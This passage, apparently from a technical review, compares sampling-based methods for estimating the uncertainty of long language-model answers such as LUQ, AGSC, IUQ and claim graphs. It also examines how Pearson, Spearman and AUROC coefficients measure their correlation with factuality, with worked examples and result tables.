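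Leaving out the neutral class also makes the result unstable when two texts are unrelated. Suppose the classifier gives a pair probabilities of 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. The support is 0.67. If the two small values are swapped, the support falls to 0.33, although the classifier is nearly certain in both cases that the texts are unrelated.

LUQ-Atomic uses claims instead of sentences, which helps when a sentence is partly right. Suppose that each Haagensen biography is a single sentence giving his place and year of birth: Copenhagen in 1979, Rio de Janeiro in 1983, and Rio de Janeiro in 1974. If the classifier returns only 0 or 1 for support, no sentence has any support and LUQ gives the maximum uncertainty of 1. LUQ-Atomic splits each sentence into one claim about the place and one about the year. The two Rio biographies support each other's birthplace,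 so each has a confidence of 0.25, the Copenhagen one has 0, and the uncertainty is 0.83.

LUQ-Atomic uses ChatGPT to split answers, and so does FActScore when it computes the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that this may favor LUQ-Atomic over methods that don't share a step with FActScore.

LUQ-Pair keeps sentences but also splits the other answer, because the classifier may struggle with a long premise. It compares the sentence with each sentence $s'$ in the other answer and keeps the highest support:

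$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, y') = \max_{s' \in y'} P(\text{entail} \mid s, s')$$

One drawback of taking the maximum over sentences is that it can't combine evidence from several of them. If another biography gives the birthplace in one sentence and the year in the next, the whole text supports "born in Rio de Janeiro in 1983", but neither sentence does so alone. The maximum can also come from an unrelated sentence with a high ratio of entailment to contradiction.

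### Four families of scores

Bouchard and colleagues sort such methods into four families. They give each sentence or claim (a "unit") in the original answer a confidence score, then average these scores to score the whole answer. Using the lowest unit score instead reduced the Pearson coefficients by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

**Unit-response scores** compare a unit $s$ with each complete sampled answer:

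$$c(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \eta(y_j, s)$$

The function $\eta$ can be the entailment probability, one minus the contradiction probability, or the two-way ratio from LUQ. With the two-way ratio, the result is LUQ's support value for sentences and LUQ-Atomic's for claims. Bouchard and colleagues score only the original answer, so this is not quite the full LUQ score. The plain entailment probability keeps the neutral class, so an unrelated answer counts as no support instead of an arbitrary amount.

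**Matched-unit scores** also split the sampled answers and take the best match in each:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{s' \in y_j} \eta(s', s)$$

LUQ-Pair compares individual sentences and uses the two-way ratio. Using one minus the contradiction probability instead works poorly, because almost any unrelated sentence then counts as an excellent match. On FactScore-STEM-Geo, the variant that did this separated right sentences from wrong ones no better than chance.

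**Question-based scores** generalize the method that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies. A language model turns each unit into a question, and the model under test answers it several times without seeing the original text. The score measures how well these answers agree. Because the answers are short, they can again be compared as in the previous section.

Writing the question is the hard part. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The full sentence listing all five professions is easier to turn into a question, because the list is the only complete answer. Very small claims can therefore hurt this family of methods, though they help the others. Farquhar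 and colleagues used larger units that could contain several claims.

**Graph-based scores**, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, pool the claims from all the answers into one list. A language model goes through the answers one by one and adds only claims that the list doesn't already cover. The graph has one point for each claim and one for each answer, with a line from each answer to every claim it entails. The number of lines at a claim is one measure of its centrality, but it equals the number of answers that support the claim, so it gives no more information than a unit-response score. Other measures of centrality also use the rest of the graph.

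Closeness centrality measures how few steps it takes to get from a claim to everything else. With $m$ answers, $N$ claims and $d(s,v)$ for the number of steps from claim $s$ to point $v$, it is

$$\text{Closeness}(s) = \frac{m + 2(N-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s, v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, with one step to each answer and two to each other claim. Suppose the three Haagensen biographies also agree that he is an actor. The six claims are then his profession, two birthplaces and three birth years. The profession has a closeness of 1, Rio has 0.68, and Copenhagen and the three years have 0.57 each.

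This ordering matches the number of supporting answers, but it won't always. Suppose the Danish biography contains one more claim that appears nowhere else. This unsupported claim is two steps from Copenhagen and makes Copenhagen look more credible by raising its closeness to 0.60, while the closeness of 1983 falls to 0.56.

Betweenness centrality has a more serious problem, which is that it gives claims a low value when all the answers agree. It counts how many of the shortest paths between other points run through a claim, splitting the count when several paths are equally short. In the six-claim example, the profession gets 17 because it is the only link between the Danish biography and the others. If all three biographies supported all six claims, each claim would get only 0.5, because there would be many equally short paths. This may explain why Bouchard and colleagues found that betweenness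 was useless for scoring whole answers.

All the claim-based methods depend on splitting answers accurately. Two of the authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and the splitting had missed three other claims.

### Asking about claims the samples agree on

Questions can also reveal a weakness in comparing long answers. Once a model has written something false, it tends to continue with details that fit. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and awards. Three of five sampled answers supported the architect claim, so the claim's support $S$ was 0.60. When asked separately for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

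Their method, IUQ, asks up to three questions about each claim and has the model estimate how far the new answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness $F$, which was 0.17 for the architect claim. Because an early invention can affect everything that follows, a weight $W$ carries the unfaithfulness forward with exponential decay:

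$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \big(1 - F(c_j)\big)\, e^{-\lambda(i-j)}, \qquad U(c_i) = S(c_i)\, W(c_i)$$

The formula for $U$ appears to contain a sign error. The architect claim gets an uncertainty of $0.60 \times 0.83 = 0.50$, but it would get 0 if no sample supported it. More support should lower the uncertainty, so the paper's code presumably combines the two quantities differently.

### Skipping and splitting neutral sentences

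AGSC tries to avoid splitting every sentence. Luo and colleagues sample five answers and score the first one against the other four. For each sentence, they average the classifier's three probabilities over the four comparisons. If entailment or contradiction has the highest average, they keep the sentence whole. If neutral does, they compute the gap

$$\Delta = \left| \bar p(\text{entail}) - \bar p(\text{contradict}) \right|$$

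They split the sentence into claims if the gap is above 0.1 and otherwise leave it out of the score. In their examples, taken from answers about the film *Black Swan*, they skip a closing sentence that calls the film a layered exploration of the pursuit of perfection, because they consider it opinion. They split a sentence stating that Darren Aronofsky directed the film and co-wrote it with Mark Heyman, because another answer supports only part of it.

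The rule affects many sentences, since 40% to 70% of the total were neutral. Luo and colleagues found that the classifier was usually almost certain of its label on biographies. With labels that certain, if one of the four answers entails a sentence and the other three are neutral, the gap is about 0.25 and AGSC splits the sentence. But if one answer entails it, one contradicts it and two are neutral, the gap is about zero and AGSC skips it, even though the answers disagree. AGSC also skips an invented detail that no other answer mentions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may skip false content if the classifier mistakes a contradiction for neutrality, but both of these cases can occur without a classifier error.

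Each remaining sentence or claim $h$ gets an uncertainty $U(h)$ of one minus its average support, with LUQ's two-way ratio as the measure of support. If an answer is too long for the classifier, the method splits it into overlapping pieces and uses the piece with the highest support.

### A topic weighting that cancels out

The last stage of AGSC is meant to reduce the influence of minor topics. It turns each unit into a vector representing its meaning, then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors as overlapping clusters. Each unit $h$ gets a membership $\gamma_{h,k}$ in each cluster $k$, and its memberships add up to one. For example, a sentence might belong 70% to a cluster about the cast and 30% to one about the plot.

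The paper then defines the mass of a cluster, the uncertainty of a cluster and the final score:

$$M_k = \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}, \qquad U_k = \frac{1}{M_k} \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\, U(h), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_k \frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j}\, U_k$$

These steps give exactly the plain average. Because each unit's memberships add up to one, the masses add up to the number of units $H$. Each $M_k$ in the final sum then cancels against the $1/M_k$ in the cluster's uncertainty:

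$$U_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_k \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\, U(h) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h U(h) \sum_k \gamma_{h,k} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h U(h)$$

For example, suppose three units have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first belongs to one cluster, the last to another, and the middle one is split evenly between them. Each cluster then has a mass of 1.5, their uncertainties are 0.133 and 0.667, and the final score is 0.4, which is also the plain average of the three units. The score equals the plain average for any number of clusters and any memberships, including the all-or-nothing memberships of K-means clustering.

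Luo and colleagues report different correlations for GPT-4.1-mini's biographies with their clustering (−0.708), without clustering (−0.679) and with K-means (−0.531). The published equations can't produce these differences if the units and their uncertainties stay the same. The version without clustering might have weighted sentences equally instead of units, which would matter for sentences that had been split, but that wouldn't explain the K-means result. The equations compare each sentence with the whole of another answer, whereas an illustration in the paper describes comparing it mainly with sentences from the same cluster, which could change the scores. Without knowing what the code does, we have no basis for crediting the reported gain to topic weighting.

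### What the methods cost

The table compares the computation each method needs for one prompt with an original answer and ten further samples, each containing five sentences or 25 claims. These counts are roughly the averages in the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues. Model calls include those that generate the ten samples, where a method needs them, but not the one that generates the original answer. The question-based methods use one question per claim or two per sentence, and six answers to each question.

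| Method | Model calls | NLI comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree score on whole answers | 10 | 110 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 10 | 50 |
| LUQ | 10 | 550 |
| LUQ-Pair | 10 | 2,750 |
| LUQ-Atomic | 21 | 2,750 |
| Claim-response, original answer only | 11 | 250 |
| Matched sentences, original answer only | 10 | 250 |
| Claim graph | 31 | 750 |
| Questions about sentences | 65 | 50 |
| Questions about claims | 176 | 125 |

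The LUQ variants take a lot of computation because they score all 11 answers. The paper gives the number of comparisons for LUQ as the square of the number of sentences, but its formulas require one comparison per sentence for each of the other answers. Bouchard and colleagues list 250 comparisons for questions about claims, but their formula and settings give 125. They left out matched claims because these would have needed about 6,250 comparisons per prompt.

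NLI comparisons take little compute compared with calls to a large model. At 250 comparisons per prompt, one modest graphics card took about two and a half hours to process one model's answers to a whole dataset. SAR needs no model calls beyond those that generate the samples, but it needs one similarity computation per token. Eleven answers of 130 tokens each would need 1,430 of these computations before SAR compared any answers with one another.

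AGSC took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic, mainly because it split fewer sentences. Since the clusters cancel out of the published score, a user who follows the equations could also skip clustering.

IUQ is among the most computationally demanding methods. For 235 biographies by GPT-4o, it generated 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers, or about 133 answers per biography. Fan and colleagues report that it uses 47% more tokens than the claim graph. However, their baseline includes nearly 100,000 tokens per item for checking claims against Wikipedia, which is part of the evaluation rather than either method. Without that step, IUQ uses about 81% more tokens.

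## What do Pearson and Spearman coefficients measure here?

For prompts with uncertainty scores $u_i$ and factuality labels $f_i$, and with $\bar u$ and $\bar f$ for the averages, the Pearson coefficient, which measures closeness to a straight line, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(f_i - \bar f)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 \, \sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}}$$

A prompt adds a negative amount to the numerator if its score is above average and its factuality is below average, or the other way round. The denominator keeps the coefficient between −1 and 1.

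The Spearman coefficient is the same formula applied to ranks. If no two prompts have the same score or the same label, there is a shortcut, which the documentation of the statistics program MedCalc gives as

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $d_i$ is the difference between a prompt's two ranks. Here are six invented prompts, ranked from the lowest value to the highest:

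| Prompt | Uncertainty | Factuality | Rank of uncertainty | Rank of factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.85 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.60 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.65 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.40 | 6 | 1 |

The averages are 0.35 and 0.70. The products in Pearson's numerator add up to −0.16, and both sums of squares are 0.175, so the coefficient is −0.16/0.175, or −0.91. For Spearman, the squared rank differences add up to 66, which gives −0.89. The score misorders two pairs of prompts, putting B ahead of C and D ahead of E.

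### Which sign is good

The coefficient's sign depends on both the label and the kind of score. Manakul and colleagues graded inaccuracy, so a working uncertainty score has a positive coefficient in their study.

An uncertainty score should correlate negatively with factuality, so a positive coefficient is a failure, whatever its size. For biographies by the model Tulu-2-70B, Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson coefficient of −0.02 and a Spearman coefficient of +0.10 for eccentricity. Comparing only their sizes would make the Spearman result look better, even though it means that the more uncertain biographies tended to be slightly more accurate.

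### Outliers, curves and rescaling

The two coefficients were close in the example because its points lie near a straight line, with no outliers. The table shows the coefficients after a few changes, each made separately to the original six prompts.

| Change | Pearson | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.91 | −0.89 |
| E's uncertainty rises from 0.5 to 2.0 | −0.36 | −0.77 |
| A's factuality falls from 0.90 to 0 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
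| The labels become 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| The logarithm of each score replaces the score | −0.84 | −0.89 |

A question with several correct answers could produce a semantic entropy score like E's 2.0. Pearson's formula squares each score's distance from the average, and E now accounts for 78% of their sum. Spearman uses only the ranking, where E moves from fifth place to sixth.

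Ranks limit how far away a point can be, but they can't repair a point in the wrong corner. If A's answers all repeat the same false story, the prompt with the lowest uncertainty also has the lowest factuality, and neither coefficient finds the relation in the other five. (In a set of 500 prompts, one such case would hardly matter.)

An outlier can also create a correlation. Suppose a model writes five good biographies with uncertainty scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 and factuality labels of 0.80, 0.85, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.80. Both coefficients are zero. Adding one refusal with the penalized scores, 1 for uncertainty and 0 for factuality, changes Pearson to −0.97 and Spearman to −0.44, although the uncertainty score still can't order the five biographies by factuality.

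With the curved labels, factuality falls slowly at first and then steeply. Spearman is −1 because the score orders the prompts perfectly, but Pearson falls short of −1 because the points don't lie on a straight line. Both coefficients can miss a relationship that changes direction. If the labels were 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, both would be zero. Something like this could happen in a real benchmark if a model gave consistent false answers about the least-known people and varied its answers about the others.

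Taking logarithms changes the distances between scores but not their order. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) states that a strictly increasing transformation of either variable leaves rank-based measures, such as Spearman, unchanged. Pearson stays the same only if the transformation is linear, such as converting fractions to percentages.

This matters for comparing methods because their scores often have arbitrary units. If a prompt's answers fall into $k$ equally large semantic sets, the number of sets is $k$ and the discrete semantic entropy is $\log k$. Over many such prompts, the two scores would order the prompts identically and have the same Spearman coefficient with factuality, but their Pearson coefficients would differ. A benchmark that used only Pearson would therefore rank one method above the other.

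In Zhang and colleagues' results, the choice of coefficient sometimes changes which method ranks higher. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, LUQ correlates more strongly with factuality than the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT on Pearson (−0.851 against −0.845) but less strongly on Spearman (−0.813 against −0.824). The same reversal occurs for Tulu-2-70B. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the two coefficients sometimes differ more. For Vicuna-33B, lexical similarity has a Pearson correlation of −0.38 and a Spearman correlation of −0.51.

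Spearman fits the stated aim of these benchmarks better, since that aim concerns only the order of the prompts. Pearson is still worth reporting alongside it, because a large gap between the two suggests outliers or a curved relationship. Such a gap is a good reason to look at the scatter plot, though *Correlation Coefficients* (Schober, Boer and Schwarte, 2018) recommends doing so in any case.

### Tied scores

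Some scores can take only a few values. The number of semantic sets, for example, is always a whole number, so many prompts share a score. For Spearman's coefficient, tied prompts are usually given the average of the ranks they occupy.

Suppose prompts A, B and C each have one semantic set, and D, E and F each have two. The first three share the rank 2 and the others share the rank 5. Every prompt with one set has a more accurate answer than every prompt with two, so the score never puts two prompts in the wrong order. Spearman is still −0.88 rather than −1, because the labels separate the prompts within each group and the score doesn't. The shortcut formula doesn't apply when ranks are tied, and here it would wrongly give −0.66.

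With ties, then, −1 may be out of reach. From the formulas in Walz and colleagues it follows that, for many prompts with distinct labels, the largest possible size of the coefficient is

$$|\rho|_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability that three prompts drawn at random all have the same score. Long answers make this limit severe, since nearly every biography forms its own semantic set. If 90% of the prompts have ten sets and the other 10% have nine, $\gamma$ is $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$ and the limit is 0.52. That is not unfair to the method, as a score that is the same for 90% of the prompts really can't order them. But it does mean that a low coefficient for the number of sets may come from a lack of distinct values, not from putting prompts in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue sum was designed to get around this.

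### From Spearman to AUROC

Studies of short answers usually label each answer as right or wrong and report the AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

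With right-or-wrong labels, the AUROC and the share $p$ of correct answers determine the Spearman coefficient. We assume many prompts and no tied scores, and define a prompt's relative rank as the share of all prompts with a lower score. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The labels (1 for right, 0 for wrong) have a variance of $p(1-p)$. Ranking two-valued labels only shifts and rescales them, so the Spearman coefficient equals the Pearson coefficient between the relative ranks and the labels.

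The covariance of any quantity with such a label is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' averages. Let $D$ be the average relative rank of the wrong answers minus that of the right ones. Then

$$|\rho| = \frac{p(1-p)\,D}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/12}} = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\;D$$

for any score that does at least as well as chance. It remains to find $D$. Write $A$ for the AUROC. On average, a wrong answer has a higher score than half of the wrong answers and a share $A$ of the right ones, so its average relative rank is $(1-p)/2 + pA$. A right answer has a higher score than half of the right answers and a share $1-A$ of the wrong ones, which gives $p/2 + (1-p)(1-A)$. Subtracting leaves $D = A - 1/2$, whatever the value of $p$. Therefore

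$$|\rho| = \sqrt{3\,p(1-p)}\;(2A - 1)$$

The table gives the size of the Spearman coefficient for several values.

| Share of correct answers | AUROC 0.8 | AUROC 0.9 | AUROC 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

A perfect score for a model that is right 90% of the time gets the same coefficient, 0.52, as a mediocre score for a model that is right half the time. The square root is again the limit caused by tied values, but here the labels are tied. Cureton (1956), in *Rank-Biserial Correlation*, removed this limit by developing a coefficient for a ranking and a two-way label that can always reach −1 and 1. Without tied scores, its size is $2A - 1$. The asymmetric grade correlation of Walz and colleagues also removes the limit, for labels of any kind.

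The same AUROC can also correspond to a weaker underlying relation when one outcome is rare. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) treats a yes-or-no outcome as a continuous quantity split at a threshold. Under this model, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 with the underlying quantity if half the cases are positive, but only 0.4 if 1% are.

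Biographies have graded labels, so computing an AUROC for them requires a cut-off. Agnimo and colleagues count a long answer as an error if its quality score, which combines the share of supported claims with their number, is below 0.5. They use the score without a cut-off for their other measures. For short answers, the studies that Santilli and colleagues list cut ROUGE-L at 0.5 or try values from 0.1 to 1.0, and one study cuts another word-overlap measure at 0.3. Any cut-off discards some of the differences between scores; one at 0.5, for example, groups 0.51 with 1.0 but separates it from 0.49.

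Spearman avoids that choice by averaging over all the possible cut-offs. Walz and colleagues prove that, for continuous labels,

$$\frac{|\rho| + 1}{2} = 6 \int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\, A_\alpha \, d\alpha$$

where $A_\alpha$ is the AUROC when the least accurate share $\alpha$ of the answers counts as wrong. (This form is for an uncertainty score with a negative coefficient.) A cut through the middle has nearly three times the weight of one that singles out the worst 10%. LUQ's Spearman coefficient of −0.81 for Gemini corresponds to an average AUROC of about 0.91, and its −0.45 for GPT-4 to about 0.73. A user who cares mainly about catching the few worst answers would want different weights.

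### Why accurate models can get lower coefficients

Suppose a new version of a model raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90% while the AUROC of an uncertainty score stays at 0.8. The score separates right from wrong answers as well as before, but its Spearman correlation with correctness falls from 0.52 to 0.31 in absolute value.

Graded labels lead to a similar problem, which statisticians call restriction of range. If the six-prompt benchmark had contained only the three easiest prompts, A, B and C, both coefficients would have been −0.50 instead of about −0.90. Their scores and labels would be the same, but these three prompts are closer together, so the one mistake in ordering them counts for more. Schober and colleagues show the same effect in simulated data, where the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.34 when the values are limited to a narrower range.

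For points scattered around a straight line, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the slope and the scatter stay the same but the standard deviation of the uncertainty scores shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its former value, the Pearson coefficient changes from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread turns −0.80 into −0.55.

A narrow range of scores likely weakened LUQ's correlation for GPT-4. The Pearson coefficient was −0.60, compared with −0.71 to −0.85 for the other five models. GPT-4's biographies had the highest average factuality, at 0.81, and the lowest average uncertainty, at 0.21, while Gemini's averages were 0.43 and 0.62. Zhang and colleagues observe that GPT-4's points are tightly clustered, with few cases of high uncertainty, and attribute this to its refusals to answer. GPT-4 answered every prompt about people of medium fame or above,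 but refused about 25% of those about "rare" people and 30% of those about "very rare" ones. The refusals removed many of the prompts that would have produced the worst biographies and the widest disagreement.

If restriction of range were the whole explanation, then by the formula above, GPT-4's scores would have a little under half the spread of Gemini's. That seems plausible from the scatter plots, but the calculation assumes that the two models have the same slope and scatter. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences among the other models. Vicuna-33B wrote the least accurate biographies and GPT-3.5 the second most accurate, but their coefficients were almost the same (−0.72 for Vicuna-33B).

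The GPT-4 results show another sign of clustering. For all seven black-box methods, the Pearson coefficient is lower than the Spearman coefficient, by 0.09 to 0.18. For the number of semantic sets and the degree score, Pearson is slightly negative and Spearman slightly positive. A few prompts with high uncertainty and poor biographies would produce this pattern if the remaining prompts were clustered together, with a weaker relationship between uncertainty and factuality. Small errors also affect the ranking more within such a cluster. GPT-4's biographies contained about 52 claims on average, so one wrong verdict shifts a label by about 0.02, which can move a biography past many others.

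Zhang and colleagues conclude that LUQ is better suited to less accurate models, which they say most need an outside measure of uncertainty. The first claim may be true, but GPT-4's weaker correlation doesn't establish it. LUQ could be just as good at telling a poor GPT-4 biography from a good one and still get −0.60, because GPT-4 wrote fewer poor ones. Comparing several methods on the same model and prompts is safer than comparing one method's coefficients across models, since all the methods are then scored against the same labels.

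### "Strong" and "moderate"

Papers often describe coefficients in words. Zhang and colleagues call a correlation very strong above 0.9, strong from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.5 to 0.7, weak from 0.3 to 0.5 and very weak from 0.1 to 0.3. They describe LUQ's correlation as moderate for GPT-4 and strong for GPT-3.5, which matches the Pearson coefficients. On the same scale, the Spearman coefficients would be weak for GPT-4 (−0.45) and moderate for GPT-3.5 (−0.67).

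They credit the scale to Schober and colleagues, but the example scale in that paper puts the line between weak and moderate at 0.40, which would make −0.45 moderate. Schober and colleagues also advise against relying on such scales. They call the cut-offs "arbitrary and inconsistent" and see no good reason to give 0.39 and 0.40 different names. *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018) compares three published scales, on which a coefficient of 0.7 is "strong" in psychology, "very strong" in political science and "moderate" in medicine.

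Labels borrowed from other fields, such as "moderate" or "strong", are even less informative here because the coefficient depends so much on the range of the prompts. Reporting the coefficient itself is more useful, with a confidence interval and a description of how much factuality varied.

Squaring the Pearson coefficient gives the share of the variance in factuality that a straight line accounts for. For LUQ this is 72% with Gemini and 36% with GPT-4. Another option is to ask how often the score puts two randomly chosen prompts in the right order. If both quantities follow a joint normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation for factuality labels, formulas in Walz and colleagues imply that this share is

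$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin |r|}{\pi}$$

A Pearson coefficient of −0.5 corresponds to ordering 67% of pairs correctly, −0.7 to 75% and −0.9 to 86%, while guessing would get 50%. Even at −0.7, where the range that Zhang and colleagues call strong begins, the score would order one pair in four incorrectly.

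## Which methods have correlated best with factuality?

The scores that have correlated best with factuality on biographies either check individual claims against the other sampled answers or compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. None of the four main studies tests the strongest methods of both kinds. The studies differ in their models, labels and answer lengths, so it is safest to compare methods within a single study.

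### LUQ and its baselines

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested seven black-box methods on biographies written by six models. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the methods' uncertainty scores and factuality, which should be close to −1 if a method works.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yi-34B | Tulu-2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUQ | −0.60 | −0.71 | −0.85 | −0.74 | −0.78 | −0.72 |
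| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | −0.53 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.67 |
| Lexical similarity | −0.45 | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| Eigenvalue sum | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.49 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| Degree score | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| Number of semantic sets | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.53 | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Eccentricity | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.02 | −0.19 |

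LUQ comes first for every model, but its average lead over SelfCheckGPT is only 0.04, which is unsurprising because the two calculations are nearly the same. Most of the improvement over the graph-based scores therefore comes from checking an answer sentence by sentence, which SelfCheckGPT already did in 2023. On average, the variants LUQ-Pair and LUQ-Atomic improve on LUQ by 0.02 and 0.04.

Lexical similarity did surprisingly well, coming within 0.04 of LUQ for GPT-3.5 and Yi without using an NLI model. But the name is misleading here, because Zhang and colleagues measured it with BERTScore. When Agnimo and colleagues report lexical similarity, they mean ROUGE-L or BLEU, which both count shared words and phrases. BERTScore uses a language model to give each token a vector reflecting the words around it. It then matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other and combines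 the average similarities from both directions. It therefore counts "doctor" and "physician" as similar, although a word-overlap measure treats them as unrelated. This makes the result good evidence for BERTScore but only weak evidence for plain word overlap.

If every prompt had the same number of answers, the degree score here differs from lexical similarity only in using an NLI model instead of BERTScore. BERTScore gave the stronger correlation for five models, and the NLI model did for one, Vicuna-33B. An NLI model is poor at detecting whether two whole biographies agree, though such models work well on single sentences.

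For the three models with open weights, the study also tested semantic entropy with token probabilities. Its correlations with factuality were −0.56, −0.51 and −0.59, much weaker than LUQ's. In this setting, splitting the answers helped more than having access to the model's probabilities.

A second set of prompts for GPT-3.5 and Yi covered 180 diseases. LUQ's coefficients were −0.67 and −0.71, close to those for biographies. The coefficient for lexical similarity weakened from −0.68 to −0.42 for GPT-3.5 but only from −0.70 to −0.64 for Yi.

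The paper doesn't state how many samples its main results used. It gives the number of people as 500, but at least one related experiment probably used the smaller hand-annotated set of 183. That experiment chose the answer of whichever model had the lowest LUQ score, and it reports shares such as 1.64% and 92.35%, which are impossible with 500 prompts but match 3 and 169 out of 183.

### Claims, sentences and whole answers

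Bouchard and colleagues ran a broader comparison on newer models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. For each prompt, they generated one original answer and ten further samples. The table shows the range of Pearson coefficients across the five models for some of the methods. These methods score confidence, so a higher coefficient is better.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
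| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness centrality | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Claim-response, entailment | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Claim-response, two-way ratio (as in LUQ-Atomic) | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.15 to 0.46 |
| Claim-response, non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Questions about claims, non-contradiction | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sentence-response, two-way ratio (as in LUQ) | 0.33 to 0.52 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
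| Matched sentences, two-way ratio (as in LUQ-Pair) | 0.10 to 0.44 | −0.12 to 0.09 |
| Whole answers, BERTScore | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Whole answers, embedding similarity | 0.37 to 0.56 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| Whole answers, non-contradiction | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Betweenness centrality | −0.34 to −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

On biographies, closeness centrality and plain claim-response entailment are nearly tied, with average correlations with factuality of 0.68 and 0.67. Closeness centrality needs about three times as many model calls and NLI comparisons, so there is little reason to build the graph it requires. The correlation for betweenness centrality has the wrong sign for all five models.

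The two-way ratio from LUQ does worse than plain entailment for every model. The difference is only 0.02 for Llama 4 but 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. The samples, claims and classifier are identical, so the loss comes from leaving out the neutral class.

BERTScore on whole answers again did well, beating all 13 sentence-based scores for every model and coming within 0.03 of closeness centrality for the two GPT models. It can't show which claims are doubtful, but a method that splits answers into claims has to beat it to justify the extra computation.

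Sentence-based scores may have done worse partly because of their labels. The study averages grades over the same units as the scores, so a sentence-based score apparently has to predict the share of supported sentences rather than supported claims. A biography had only about five sentences, which allows few distinct labels, and one unsupported detail can make a whole sentence count as wrong. Between 35% and 53% of sentences were graded as supported, compared with 65% to 79% of claims.

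On science and geography, the best coefficient for each model fell to between 0.37 and 0.62, and the ranking of methods changed. Some form of non-contradiction came first for all five models, while BERTScore's coefficients averaged almost zero. This may be because the models were asked for "some facts" about a topic, so two accurate answers can contain different facts. Entailment and text similarity both count that difference as disagreement, but non-contradiction doesn't. Bouchard and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that errors in the claim scores build up when the method averages them.

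For every model, the question-based non-contradiction score correlated better with the factuality of whole answers than entailment did, but it was worse at identifying wrong claims. For single claims about science and geography, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for entailment. Averaging over 25 to 32 claims can turn a weak signal about each claim into a useful one about the topic, provided that the errors on different claims partly cancel.

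How a method combines its claim scores also matters. Bouchard and colleagues tried a geometric mean and an average weighted by rank. Both were competitive with the plain average, but the alternatives gave a higher correlation in only about a fifth of the combinations of model and method. The factuality label is the unweighted share of supported claims, which favors the plain average. Taking the minimum did worst, since the score depends on one claim out of about 25. A user who wants to catch any unsupported claim might still prefer the minimum, and correlation with average factuality doesn't measure how well it does that.

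### Semantic isotropy

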